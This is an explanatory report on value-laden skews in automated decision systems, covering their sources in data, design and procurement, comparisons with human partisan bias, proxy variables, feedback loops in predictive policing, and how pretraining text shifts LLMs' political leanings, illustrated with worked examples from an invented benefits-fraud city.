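# Value-laden skews in automated decision systems: their sources and how to audit for them

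## What does it mean to say that an automated decision system is skewed?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or strongly shapes, a decision about a person. Banks use such systems for loan applications, employers for CVs, courts for bail decisions, and benefit offices for claims that might be fraudulent. Some systems follow rules an official wrote, others apply a statistical model fitted to records of past cases, and some now use a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A system is skewed when its decisions tilt systematically for or against some group, viewpoint or outcome. Random errors, however many, do not make a system skewed.

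This report says "skew" where most people would say "bias", because "bias" has too many meanings to be much help. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, sorted the abstracts of 6,520 papers by topic and found no shared definition. Some researchers treated bias as a social wrong, others as a technical fault or just a statistical parameter to tune. "Skew" also leaves open whether the system is unfair, which is usually the thing in dispute.

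### From past cases to a letter

An imaginary city pays housing benefit to 10,000 households and suspects that some claims are fraudulent. Its investigators cannot visit every household, so the city gives a computer the files of 4,000 households that they investigated in earlier years. These files are the training data. Each file records how long the household has lived at its address, how often its income changed last year, and its postcode. These are the features, the facts that the model may use. Each file also has a label, which here is the investigator's verdict, "fraud" or "no fraud". A learning algorithm then searches for the weighting of the features that best reproduces the labels, and the result is the model.

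A model's target variable is the quantity it learns to predict. The city wants to detect fraud, but the training data contains only investigators' verdicts, so the target variable is "an investigator recorded fraud". The two differ because investigators miss some fraud and sometimes mistake an honest error on a form for deceit.

Features can carry more information than their names suggest. Suppose the city leaves country of birth out of the files. If most foreign-born claimants live in two postcodes, a weight on postcode will have much of the effect that a weight on birthplace would have had, so postcode is a proxy for birthplace. Even the first letter of a surname can be a proxy for race. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, calculated from US census data that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of those who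 identified as white.

The city now runs the model on its 10,000 current claims. Each claim gets a score from 0 to 100, an estimate of the chance that it is fraudulent. The city picks a threshold, say 25, and every household at or above it receives a letter: come to an interview, bring your bank statements, and payments stop until you do. Suppose also that somebody knows the truth about every household. (In practice nobody does, since investigators rarely visit the households with low scores.) The results look like this:

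| | Letter | No letter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claim | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Honest claim | 500 | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of claims that are fraudulent, is 500 in 10,000, or 5%. The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, such as being hired for a job. Here the favourable decision is being left alone by the city, so the selection rate is 92%. The 500 honest households that got a letter are false positives, and the 200 fraudulent ones that did not are false negatives.

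Error rates need more care than counts because the same errors can look rare or common depending on the denominator. The 500 letters sent to honest households reached about 5.3% of the 9,500 honest households, but they made up 62.5% of the 800 letters sent. Statisticians reserve "false positive rate" for the first figure, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines it as the second, so it helps to check which one a writer means.

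An LLM produces its answers differently. In pretraining, its developer trains it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, hardly any of which concerns housing benefit. In post-training, people or other models rate its answers, and the developer adjusts it to favour the kind that rate well. The company that deploys it then writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that precedes every case. The city could paste in a claimant's file and ask whether to call the household to an interview. Nobody involved needs to have chosen a feature or labelled a fraud case, and there may be no score. The nearest thing to a threshold could be a phrase in the system prompt, such as "if in doubt, recommend an interview". The other terms still apply, because the recommendations still produce false positives and false negatives, and a surname in the file can still work as a proxy.

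### Three claims that share a word

"Bias" comes from the Old French *biais*, a slant. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) tentatively traces the word's negative connotation in statistics to Ronald Fisher, who used it for the gap between an estimate and the true value. Calling a system biased today may mean that it errs more in one direction than in the other (statistical bias), that it treats some group unfairly (moral bias), or that it embodies a judgement on which reasonable people differ (it is value-laden). These often occur together, which is presumably why people confuse them, but the invented city could have any one of them without the others.

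Suppose a fault in a data feed adds five points to every score. The model now overstates every household's risk of fraud, which is statistical bias in the textbook sense. The city notices and raises its threshold from 25 to 30. Because the same 800 households still get the same letter, the bug has wronged nobody, and it reflects no view about benefits or claimants.

Now suppose somebody has fixed the feed and the scores are right, but the city is short of interviewers and interviews the 800 households in alphabetical order. Payments stay frozen until the interview, so households at the end of the alphabet wait two weeks longer for their money. In many cities those households are disproportionately of Chinese descent. This is unfair, even though no estimate is wrong and nobody took a view on who ought to wait. Once somebody points the pattern out, nobody is likely to defend it. Something close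 to this happened in the Toronto area in the 2020/21 school year. Stinson recounts that school boards assigned children to online classes alphabetically and were slow to hire enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late.

Finally, suppose the city randomly chooses whom to interview, and the model's error rates are the same for every group anyone thinks to check. The city still has to set a threshold. At 25, it catches 300 fraudulent claims but also sends letters to 500 honest households. A neighbouring city might set the threshold at 50, which would spare many of those households but let more fraud through. The training data cannot show which city is right, because they disagree about how bad it is to freeze an honest family's rent money. The system is therefore value-laden even though it is neither inaccurate nor unfair to one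 group relative to another.

Practically every system that acts on a score is value-laden in some respect, because somebody has to choose the threshold. Calling a system value-laden is therefore informative only if we also specify the judgement involved and who might reasonably reject it.

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) separates the senses of bias by treating it as deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. In the US figures it cites, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both numbers deviate from women's share of the population. Whether either is a moral bias depends on how the numbers came about and on what the distribution of jobs ought to be, neither of which can be determined from the percentages alone. The standards can also conflict. A developer who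 builds a model to allocate health care might deliberately train it on data that depict a fairer population than the real one, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. The invented city would face the same trade-off if the law barred it from using a feature that did help predict fraud.

Two people can therefore argue about the city's model at length without disagreeing. One shows that the scores are accurate, the other that honest foreign-born households get more letters than honest native-born ones, and both may be right. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes the general point that a judgement of bias presupposes a normative baseline, some idea of how things should have come out. In the alphabetical queue, the critic supplies that baseline, and nobody built it into the system. So a system can be unfair even though its makers never considered fairness.

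### Where a skew comes from

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) is the classic attempt to sort biases by origin, and it covers only moral bias. They call a system biased if it discriminates systematically and unfairly, denying people a good or assigning them a bad outcome on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. They divide such bias into three types.

Preexisting bias is present before the system is built, either in society at large or in the people who commission and design it. The taxonomy's example is a program that advises a bank on loans and marks applicants down for living in a poor or high-crime neighbourhood, because the bank or its programmers already considered such people bad risks. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) note in their summary of the taxonomy, in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, that this mostly happens without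 anyone intending it.

Technical bias arises from the limits of the tools, or from forcing something vague and human into a form that a computer can handle. One of Friedman and Nissenbaum's cases is a flight-booking display too small to show every flight at once. Travel agents book mostly from the first screen, so the airlines on later screens lose business. (The name invites confusion with statistical bias. The booking display estimates nothing, so it has no statistical bias, but it may well be unfair.)

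Emergent bias appears only when a system is in use, typically some time after it was designed. It can arise because society has changed since then, or because the real users differ from those the designers imagined. For example, a system that gives written instructions works poorly if it was designed for people who can read and is then installed where many people cannot.

Stinson, who argues against the claim that algorithms themselves cannot be biased, thinks this is a good start but too coarse. Her test case is Street Bump, an app that the City of Boston developed in 2012 to find potholes without sending anyone to look for them. The app uses a phone's motion sensor and GPS to record each jolt as a resident drives. The researcher Kate Crawford soon argued that it gathers data mainly where smartphones are common, and so neglects the poorer parts of the city and those with many elderly residents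 (Education Week, 2013).

Stinson concludes that "it is hard to say" which type of bias this is, and that seems right. The unequal spread of smartphones existed before the app, so the bias looks preexisting. The app depends on hardware that only certain phones have, which sounds technical. And the designers expected a kind of user that many neighbourhoods lacked, which is a textbook case of emergent bias. A single skew can easily be of all three types, because "preexisting" describes a condition of society, "technical" a property of a tool, and "emergent" a moment in time.

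Crawford identified a skew that Street Bump would have had if it were fully open, but nobody had measured such a skew in Boston's road repairs. The usual story, in which poor districts lose out, therefore goes further than the record, as does Stinson's claim that the app fails in its goal of making road repair fairer. According to the White House's *Big Data* (2014), the team spotted the problem before launch and gave the app first to the city's road inspectors, who cover every district equally. O'Leary (2013), in *Exploiting Big Data from Mobile Device Sensor-Based Apps*, confirms that anyone could download the app but that Boston was still using only its own employees' data. He also gives a more practical reason for starting with employees: officials wanted to learn to handle the volume of data before accepting it from the public. Both accounts draw on the same project manager, so they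 are not fully independent. By 2014 residents were contributing data as well, so the skew could have arisen then.

The correction does not fix the taxonomy, since a foreseen skew is as hard to classify as a real one. Stinson proposes asking separately who, if anyone, is responsible for the bias and where in the system it occurs. A dataset can be lopsided even if nobody was careless, and well-meaning programmers can build an unfair model. She locates bias by stage of the workflow: choosing a problem, collecting data, designing the algorithm, building the model and using it. Jarrahi and colleagues report that the review literature more often divides the sources into data, model and user interaction.

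For systems that institutions use to make decisions about people, it is more practical to divide the sources of value judgements slightly differently, into data, design and procurement. Data covers which past cases the model learns from and who wrote the labels. Design covers the target variable, the features and the threshold, and for an LLM the ratings used in post-training. Procurement covers the purchase and the terms on which the buyer uses the system. It is a separate category because institutions often buy systems that a vendor built for other customers. Danks and London describe how a health-care system moved from a research hospital to a rural clinic may allocate care badly because its design presumes the hospital's resources.

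Data, design and procurement all played a part in Street Bump, and they are easier to tell apart here. The data depended on who drove with a phone and on what they drove. O'Leary mentions a user who covered the same 3.5 miles in two cars and registered 50 potholes in a four-wheel drive and one in a Jaguar. If anything, that skew would count against the owners of comfortable cars. Accepting only iPhones at first was a design choice, made because the motion sensors in other phones gave different readings for the same bump. In procurement, Boston outsourced the development to a firm it found through an open competition, but it decided for itself whose data would count, and that decision kept the smartphone skew out of the early data.

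## Can a machine's skew be compared to a person's ideological bias?

A machine's skew is partly comparable to a person's ideological bias, depending on which aspect of that bias we mean. A model that scores people can be skewed as consistently as a partisan, but it lacks most of the features that make a bias ideological. An LLM might have more of them, since it can take positions on many subjects and respond to arguments.

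A person has an ideological bias if she tends to judge people or evidence in line with a political outlook where that outlook should not count. Voting for her own party does not qualify, but marking down a pupil whose parents vote for the other one does. In its full form the bias has four features:

1. A consistent direction. Her judgements lean the same way case after case.
2. Coherence across issues. Her view of prison sentences helps to predict her view of housing benefit, although neither implies the other.
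3. Favour for her own side. She belongs to a camp and treats its members better.
4. Motives that resist contrary evidence. She wants a conclusion to be true, so evidence against it has to clear a higher bar than evidence for it.

People can have some of these without the others, and studies of people rarely catch more than one or two at a time.

### Partisans with CVs, judges with defendants

Favour for one's own side is the easiest kind of bias to demonstrate. In *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015), Iyengar and Westwood asked 1,021 American adults to help award a scholarship. The cover story was that an anonymous donor had given $30,000 and the committee could not choose between two school-leavers. Each participant read two short CVs. Some chose between the president of the Young Democrats and the president of the Young Republicans, and the rest between a candidate with a stereotypically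 white name and one with a stereotypically black name. The researchers randomly gave each candidate a grade average of 3.5 or 4.0.

About 80% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans picked the candidate from their own party. Better grades did not rescue the opponent. When the Republican candidate had the higher average, a Democrat still had only a 30% chance of choosing him. (For Republicans facing a better-qualified Democrat the paper gives 15%, with a confidence interval of 16% to 35%, so one of those numbers is presumably a misprint.)

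Iyengar and Westwood's conclusion that party simply trumped merit is a little too strong. A Democrat's chance of choosing the Republican rose from 14% when the Republican had the worse grades to 30% when the Republican had the better ones, as we would expect if Democrats gave some weight to merit. With only 255 Democrats spread over the different grade combinations, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

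Race had a different effect. White participants chose the black candidate 56% of the time, and most of them preferred the white candidate only when his grades were better. Iyengar and Westwood think the most plausible explanation is that social norms discourage people from showing a racial preference, and that no comparable norms discourage a partisan one.

In a further experiment, 1,252 people divided $10 with a stranger. They gave a fellow partisan 67 cents more, and an opponent 63 cents less, than they gave a stranger whose politics were not stated. In a version where the researchers tripled the gift and the stranger could return some of it, the bonus for fellow partisans fell to 30 cents, but the penalty for opponents stayed at 63 cents. So partisans distrust the other side as well as favoring their own, and will forgo a possible profit because of that distrust.

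Partisan bias does not require coherent political views. Iyengar and Westwood regard party loyalty in the United States as more emotional than ideological, and they cite evidence that partisans know little about what their parties propose.

*Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions* (Cohen and Yang, 2019) examined 546,916 federal sentences that 1,398 US judges passed between 1999 and 2015. The study was observational, but most federal courts assign cases by some kind of random draw, so Republican and Democratic appointees in the same court should see similar defendants, and the records suggest that they do. Black defendants received about 4.6 months more than similar non-black defendants under Democratic appointees, and the gap was 3.0 months wider under Republican appointees. Women received shorter sentences than similar men from both groups of judges, and that gap was 2.0 months wider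 under Republican appointees.

In 2005 the Supreme Court, in *United States v. Booker*, made the mandatory sentencing guidelines advisory. If judges' own preferences influenced their sentences, this added freedom should have widened the difference between Republican and Democratic appointees. The difference in their racial gaps did grow, from 2.4 months to 4.7, although the evidence for the increase is fairly weak (p = 0.08). It grew because Democratic appointees narrowed their own racial gap, not because Republican appointees became harsher. Among judges with more years on the bench, the two groups sentenced more alike.

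Cohen and Yang could match only about half of all sentences to a judge, and those cases were more serious than average. Defendants were randomly assigned to judges, which can show that the two groups of judges sentence differently, but the judges' politics were not random, so something else about them might explain the difference. The difference remained after Cohen and Yang controlled for the judges' race, sex and experience as prosecutors. They measured a consistent direction in sentencing and hardly any favouritism towards the judges' own side, because they compared defendants by race and sex, not by party.

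Motives are harder to observe. Peters (2022), in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, cites a meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues, who found that both liberals and conservatives rated the same information more favourably when it supported their own side. This is about the strongest evidence experiments can give that a person wants a conclusion to be true.

### Is it a category mistake to call an algorithm biased?

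In June 2020, a picture circulated on Twitter showing that software for sharpening blurred photographs had turned a recognisable image of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He said the developers had trained the software mainly on white faces, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African.

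Stinson, who recounts the exchange, also describes a more sweeping view, that calling an algorithm biased is a category mistake because algorithms are mathematics and mathematics has no morals. On this view, only data or people can be biased. LeCun's position in his tweet was narrower, since he called the systems biased and disputed only the cause.

In reply, Stinson agrees that bias makes no sense if "algorithm" means a bare piece of logic, but says it is obviously possible if the word means a whole decision system in use. She prefers a sense in between, a set of rules for a particular task, and argues that the same rules can be harmless for one task and unfair for another. Her example is alphabetical order. She once supervised an exam for which the university had sorted students into halls by surname. All but one of the roughly 80 students whose names began with Z were Asian, but their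 hall had the same desks and lighting as the others, so the sorting did not disadvantage them. In the Toronto schools the same rule was unfair, because teachers were scarce. Correcting the data could not have fixed this, because the data were already correct.

The alphabet involves no machine learning, but Stinson also cites work by Ghadiri and colleagues on k-means, a standard machine-learning method that groups data points by minimising their total distance from a chosen number of centres. Imagine a road with 100 households at kilometre 0, another 100 at kilometre 10 and five at kilometre 20. If the city opens two benefit offices and minimises total distance, it will put them at kilometres 0 and 10. The total is then 50 km, all of it travelled by the five remote households. If the city instead gives those five an office of their own and puts the other at kilometre 5, the total rises to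 1,000 km. The map is complete and accurate in both cases, so collecting more data would not settle whether the first plan is unfair or merely sensible. That depends on how we weigh ten kilometres for a few people against five for many.

The category-mistake view may be true of bare mathematics, but a benefit office never uses bare mathematics. LeCun may well have been right about the photograph, but his explanation does not generalise. Even so, alphabetical order is unlike an ideologue. An ideologue keeps the same outlook in the exam hall and on the school board, whereas alphabetical order is unfair in one of those settings and harmless in the other.

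### A tilt that nobody stored

Gabbrielle Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* compares bias in machines with implicit bias in people, which can influence a person's judgements without her endorsing it. Johnson imagines a program with a list of people, each with an age and a label, "good with computers" or "bad with computers". Most of the older people are labelled "bad". To classify a newcomer, the program finds, say, the five people on the list who are closest in age and assigns the label that most of them have. It will usually classify a 75-year-old as bad with computers. But the program doesn't contain the rule "old people are bad with computers". It has a list and a method for finding the closest matches, and the same method could tell skis from snowboards by length and width.

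Johnson argues that some human biases work like this too. A person may treat old people exactly as if she believed a stereotype about them, even though no such belief is stored in her mind. As evidence that human and machine patterns match, Johnson cites Caliskan and colleagues (2017), who trained a program on 840 billion words from the internet. The program associated words much as people do in tests of implicit bias. For instance, it paired women's names with family more readily than with careers.

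If a bias is not stored as a belief, it cannot be removed by deleting one. Removing race from the data leaves its proxies in place, and a person who resolves to ignore race may still react to an accent or an address. Johnson calls this the Proxy Problem. Discouraging proxies risks making the judgements less accurate, and she sees no purely technical solution.

A machine's skew does resemble a person's ideological bias, but the resemblance is easy to establish. Johnson holds that bias exists wherever anyone or anything generalises from known cases to new ones, so the ski sorter is biased as well. Her program and a prejudiced person both lean consistently in one direction, though she does not claim that the program has a side or a motive. Her argument matters more for how to conduct an audit. If a person or a program can act on a prejudice without storing it, questioning the person or reading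 the code may reveal nothing, and the auditor has to examine the decisions.

### The argument from inductive risk

Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, goes further. She argues that no program that people use for real decisions could be free of values, even if a superhuman engineer had built it. One of her arguments goes back to the philosopher Richard Rudner, who made it about scientists in 1953. For a decision program it runs as follows:

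1. The program draws conclusions about new cases from old ones.
2. Any such conclusion may be wrong, because old cases never guarantee what the next one will be like.
3. Before the program can act on a conclusion, somebody has to settle how strong the evidence must be.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, which the data cannot answer.
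6. So every program that acts on its conclusions rests on a value judgement.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which Johnson supports with examples. An engineer should demand more certainty about a seat belt buckle than about a trouser belt buckle. Software that detects human shapes need only be right 70% of the time if it switches on the lights in an office, but it should be nearly perfect in a self-driving car. The invented city's threshold of 25 is a judgement of this kind, whether or not anyone in the benefit office thinks of it that way.

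Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave decisions to others. Makers of risk scores can make the same defence. COMPAS, a program that many US judges consult, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker's guide presents assessment as the first of five steps and leaves later steps, such as interpreting the result and making a plan, to the professionals. A judge might use the same score to refuse bail or to decide who gets help staying out of trouble, and a mistake has different consequences in each case. On this view, ethical questions arise only when the judge acts on the score.

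Rudner had anticipated this argument. He wrote that to report a probability of 70% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey's defenders deny that having a degree of confidence amounts to accepting anything. Johnson does not settle the dispute, and she concedes that a computer may come closer than a scientist to the ideal reasoner that Jeffrey's view requires. But she answers that most programs do more than report probabilities, because their users want them to sort and classify. She adds that risk scores sway judges who are officially free to ignore them.

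This seems right, though when a program only reports a probability, the value judgement passes to whoever decides what counts as a high score.

Johnson's other argument, taken from the philosopher Helen Longino, is that engineers can't keep a model's design neutral by caring only about scientific virtues such as accuracy and simplicity, because simplicity can favour whoever is treated as the standard case. In 1992 the US drug regulator approved the sleeping pill Ambien with the same recommended dose for both sexes, because the trials had taken the simpler course of treating everybody as a man and ignored average sex differences in metabolism. Twenty years later researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should. A critic could answer that this was just bad science, since the simple model was inaccurate for women and could have been rejected on that ground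 alone. The argument from inductive risk is harder to answer.

The six steps also do not imply that the judgement is left-wing or right-wing, or that the judgements behind different programs fit together. Anyone who acts under uncertainty makes a judgement of this kind, including the manufacturer of a smoke alarm.

### Why political bias might slip in unnoticed

Most people who feel racial prejudice know not to show it at work, but Peters argues that no equally strong norm restrains political hostility. Politicians and the media display it openly. He accepts that a healthy democracy needs some of it, but it also spills over into places where it does not belong. He cites surveys in which many academics said they were willing to discriminate against colleagues with opposing politics, and remarks that the same finding about women would have caused an outcry.

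Peters then applies this to hiring software. When people label old CVs "suitable" or "unsuitable" to train a model, he expects political dislike to affect their labels more than racial dislike does, and people to be less likely to notice it. Labelling is one of three ways he describes that data can lead to bias. The law also offers less protection against political bias. According to Peters, Germany and the EU protect political belief from discrimination, but the UK and many US states do not.

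Applicants cannot necessarily protect themselves by keeping their politics private, either. Peters cites a study by Michal Kosinski, who used facial recognition software to tell liberals from conservatives. Given pairs of one liberal and one conservative, the software picked correctly 72% of the time, against 55% for human judges and 50% for guessing.

This prediction is plausible, but nearly all the evidence for it concerns people. The biased hiring models in Peters's paper are hypothetical, and the scholarship study he relies on tested members of an online panel, not recruiters. Peters claims that political bias in software is easier to acquire and harder to spot than racial or gender bias, not that it is more common or more harmful.

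Bias about people's politics also differs from bias that comes from holding political views, and Peters is writing about the first kind. One of his examples is a hiring model trained on records from Silicon Valley, where conservatives and the radical left are both scarce. Such a model could mark down both groups, which a partisan would be unlikely to do. It would have learned what the usual employee looks like, and its skew would be political only in the sense that it harmed people with particular politics.

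### Politics without opinions

Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) offers a way to call a machine political without claiming that it has opinions. In Stinson's summary, a technology is political if people design it to settle a political issue, or if it requires, or fits especially well with, particular political relationships. Stinson thinks training a model for the highest average accuracy is political in the second sense, because it fits well with putting the majority first.

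Suppose a model is correct for 95% of the 900 people in a majority group and 60% of the 100 people in a minority group. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%. Raising accuracy by one percentage point for the majority improves overall accuracy nine times as much as doing the same for the minority, so a developer who cares only about overall accuracy will work on the majority first, however badly the model does for the minority.

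Liao and Huebner (2020) set a stricter test for calling a thing oppressive. It must be biased in the same direction as an oppressive social system, be a product of that system, and help to keep the system going. Stinson applies this test to the UK's A-levels in 2020, when the pandemic stopped the exams and a model adjusted the teachers' grades. The model relied heavily on each school's past results, so a pupil at a school that had never produced a top grade could not get one, however good her own record was. Stinson finds that the model clearly worked against poorer pupils and helped to keep them disadvantaged. She considers it only likely that the class system also caused the model's design.

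Winner's idea suits decision systems better than the concept of ideology does, because it concerns who gains from a machine rather than what the machine believes. Its weakness is that almost any technology fits well with some arrangement of power. Liao and Huebner's conditions at least require evidence about where the technology came from and what it does.

### Looking for the four features in software

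A scoring model can easily have a consistent direction. It applies the same weights to every case, so its tilt should be steadier than that of the judges, which varied with their experience and with the law. An auditor can compare outcomes over many cases, as Cohen and Yang did, or change one detail of a file, as Iyengar and Westwood did, and check whether the gap stays in the same direction. An LLM can have a consistent direction too, but its answer may change with the wording of the prompt or from one run to the next, so the tilt has to persist when the prompt is reworded and repeated before it counts as consistent.

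A typical scoring model can't show coherence across issues, because it deals with only one. The invented city's model, for example, has no output about policing or taxes to compare with its skew. If the same city also chose severe thresholds for school exclusions and parking fines, the pattern would reflect the city's outlook rather than the model's. An LLM could in principle be coherent, since it answers questions on any subject and learned from text in which certain opinions tend to occur together. A lean towards the same camp on many logically unconnected issues would be evidence of such coherence. The evidence would be stronger if the lean appeared when the LLM decided cases as well as when it answered questionnaires.

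A scoring model has no side of its own, but it can learn to favour one from the decisions of people who do. Suppose a developer trained one model on the scholarship choices of the Democrats in Iyengar and Westwood's study and another on those of the Republicans. The first would learn to score members of the Young Democrats higher, and the second members of the Young Republicans. Swapping the clubs on two CVs would reveal the bias in each model. Both models would behave like partisans, although neither represents either group as its own.

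An LLM's skew could come closer to a person's ideological bias. The company that deploys the LLM can write in the system prompt that it works for a particular party, and post-training could leave it with a more lasting self-description. An auditor can test this by varying the description while keeping the CVs the same. If the LLM's choices change to match the description, it has something that functions like loyalty, but if they lean the same way regardless, it has only a consistent skew.

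The last feature of ideological bias to compare is a motive to resist contrary evidence. Between updates, a scoring model ignores all new evidence, whichever way it points, so this is not motivated resistance. When its developer retrains it on corrected records, its scores move towards what those records show, whichever group gains. If the model had such a motive, its scores would shift much less for one of two equally large and well-supported corrections in opposite directions. There is no reason to expect this difference from an ordinary scoring model beyond what its data and settings explain. Officials can still cause its mistakes to persist by investigating only the households it flags, because its errors about everyone else then never reach the records.

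An LLM can read evidence and comment on it, so experiments on motivated reasoning in people can be run on it almost unchanged. A researcher can show it two studies with identical methods and opposite results, and ask how reliable each one is. If it regularly finds more fault with the study that goes against its usual lean, its behavior outwardly resembles motivated reasoning. This would not prove that it wants anything, since it might have learned the habit from human-written training text. But psychologists infer motives in people from the same kind of asymmetry, so anyone who requires more evidence for an LLM should say what that evidence would be.

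## How do value judgements enter through training data?

Training data can carry value judgements into a model in at least five ways, most of which do not require anyone to be prejudiced.

Value judgements enter most obviously through the labels, which record what people decided, whether or not they were right. In the 1980s, a British medical school developed a program to sort applications and trained it on its past admissions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) recounts the case and quotes a British medical journal's comment that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

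The same thing could happen in the invented city. Suppose that, for both native-born and foreign-born households, 5% of claims are fraudulent and another 20% contain an honest mistake. Investigators label 10% of the honest mistakes as fraud when the household is native-born, and 30% when it is foreign-born. As a result, 7% of claims from native-born households are labelled as fraud, compared with 11% from foreign-born households, and the model learns that difference. The model will look accurate if the city tests it on files held back from training, because the same investigators labelled those files too.

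Even with correct labels, a model can be wrong about a group that is underrepresented in its training data. Peters gives the example of a diagnostic model trained on records from hospitals that mostly treat rich white men. Suppose that in the city, 40% of salaried households with frequent income changes are committing fraud, compared with only 4% of seasonal workers with frequent changes, whose income normally varies. Half the current claims with frequent changes come from seasonal workers, but the training data contains 200 such files from salaried households and only 50 from seasonal workers. Those 250 files include 82 frauds, so a model that looks only at income changes will give everyone with frequent changes a score of 33, and at a threshold of 25 they will all get letters. With 125 files from each group, there would have been 55 frauds, a score of 22, and no letters.

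Even with correct labels and a representative sample, training data reflect an unequal world. Peters imagines a university that trains a scholarship model on past students' CVs and later achievements, in a place where structural disadvantages hold liberal students back. The model then ranks a liberal applicant below a conservative one with identical grades. Suppose liberal students more often work night shifts to pay their rent. The model is right about liberal students on average, but it also marks down a liberal applicant who has never worked a night shift. Recording night shifts might help that applicant, but not the students who do work them. More data cannot settle whether those students should lose a scholarship for that reason.

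A fourth problem is that institutions often learn outcomes only for the people they chose to hire, release or investigate. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with jobs and 100 without. She releases 90 of those with jobs but only 20 of those without, choosing the 20 whose relatives came to court to vouch for them. The files don't record this. In both groups, 10% of those released fail to return for trial (nine of the 90 and two of the 20), so a model trained on these files will treat unemployment as irrelevant to that risk. That may be correct, but the 80 unemployed defendants she jailed might have absconded far more often, and nobody can tell from the records. Employers likewise don't know how the applicants they rejected would have performed. The invented city could fill the gap by interviewing some households at random, but a court can hardly release defendants at random.

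### Two districts and a hundred patrols

If a model's output determines where an institution looks next, an existing skew also affects the data the institution collects later. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average crime rate, where the police record more offences because they watch it more closely. He warns that predictions based on such records could amplify the skew. Whether they do depends on how the police use the records to decide where to patrol.

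Take two districts, North and South, with 1,000 offences a year each. The police have 100 patrols, and for some forgotten reason 60 of them are in North. Each patrol records five offences a year wherever it goes, so the first year's records show 300 offences in North and 200 in South. The table gives the number of patrols in North under three different rules:

| Year | Patrols follow recorded offences proportionally | Ten patrols a year move to the district with more recorded offences | Proportional, but residents also report 100 offences in each district |
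|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 57 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 55 |
| 4 | 60 | 90 | 54 |
| 5 | 60 | 100 | 53 |

Under the plain proportional rule, the skew stays the same, and each year's records appear to justify it. Moving ten patrols a year towards the apparent hot spot instead amplifies the skew. By year five, the records list 500 offences in North and none in South, although the true numbers have not changed. Software that ranks places or people and acts on the top of the list works more like this second rule, because a small difference in score can decide who gets all the attention.

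Residents' reports correct the skew because they do not depend on where the patrols are. When they are included, the first year's totals are 400 for North and 300 for South, which sends 57 patrols to North, and the gap keeps closing. But this works only if residents of both districts report equally often. If people in South distrusted the police and reported 50 offences instead of 100, two thirds of the patrols would eventually go to North.

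### Why deleting a protected attribute fails

If a city finds that its model is harsher on foreign-born households, it may delete country of birth from the files, but postcode remains as a proxy. A sample of 3,000 households can illustrate how much of the skew survives, using the earlier labels that show fraud in 11% of foreign-born and 7% of native-born households. The two postcodes where most foreign-born claimants live contain 800 foreign-born and 200 native-born households. The other postcodes contain 200 foreign-born and 1,800 native-born households.

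A model that uses only place of birth gives foreign-born households a score of 11 and native-born ones a score of 7. If the city interviews every household that scores above 10, it interviews all the foreign-born households and none of the native-born ones. A model that uses only the postcode gives each household the average score for its area, which is 10.2 in the two postcodes and 7.4 elsewhere. With the same cutoff, the city interviews 80% of foreign-born households and 10% of native-born ones. Most of the skew remains, and 200 native-born households are now interviewed because of their address.

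The city could delete the postcode as well, but other features may act as proxies for the same protected attribute. Peters notes that a CV can reveal an applicant's politics through campaign work, publications, previous jobs or the subject of a degree. About 43% of US recruiters also look at applicants' social media, according to a survey he cites, and a developer could train hiring software to do the same. Deleting everything that correlates with a protected attribute may leave the system with little information for making predictions.

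Deleting a field can even do harm. The city might delete the field that identifies seasonal work because most seasonal workers are migrants. The model then could not learn that frequent income changes are usually innocent among seasonal workers, even with more files. And if the city keeps no record of birthplace, it cannot check whether foreign-born households get more letters.

### Pretraining text

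LLMs learn from labels mostly in post-training, but the mixture of opinions in their pretraining text can also influence them. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued training RoBERTa and GPT-2, two models from 2019 that are tiny by current standards, on six collections of text, which were left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning and came from either news sites or Reddit. They then gave each model a political questionnaire and scored its answers from -10 to 10 on a social and an economic scale.

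The models generally moved towards the politics of the text they were trained on, but most shifts were small. The most striking shift was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to -3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score more than news did (1.60 points on average against 0.64), but news changed its economic score more. Training for longer on more text did not push the model to the extremes.

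Feng and colleagues also trained these versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, which is closer to what a decision system does. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit scored 89.8 on hate speech against black people and 85.1 on hate speech against white people. The version trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 88.0 and 86.9. The differences are small, and a content moderator who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss them.

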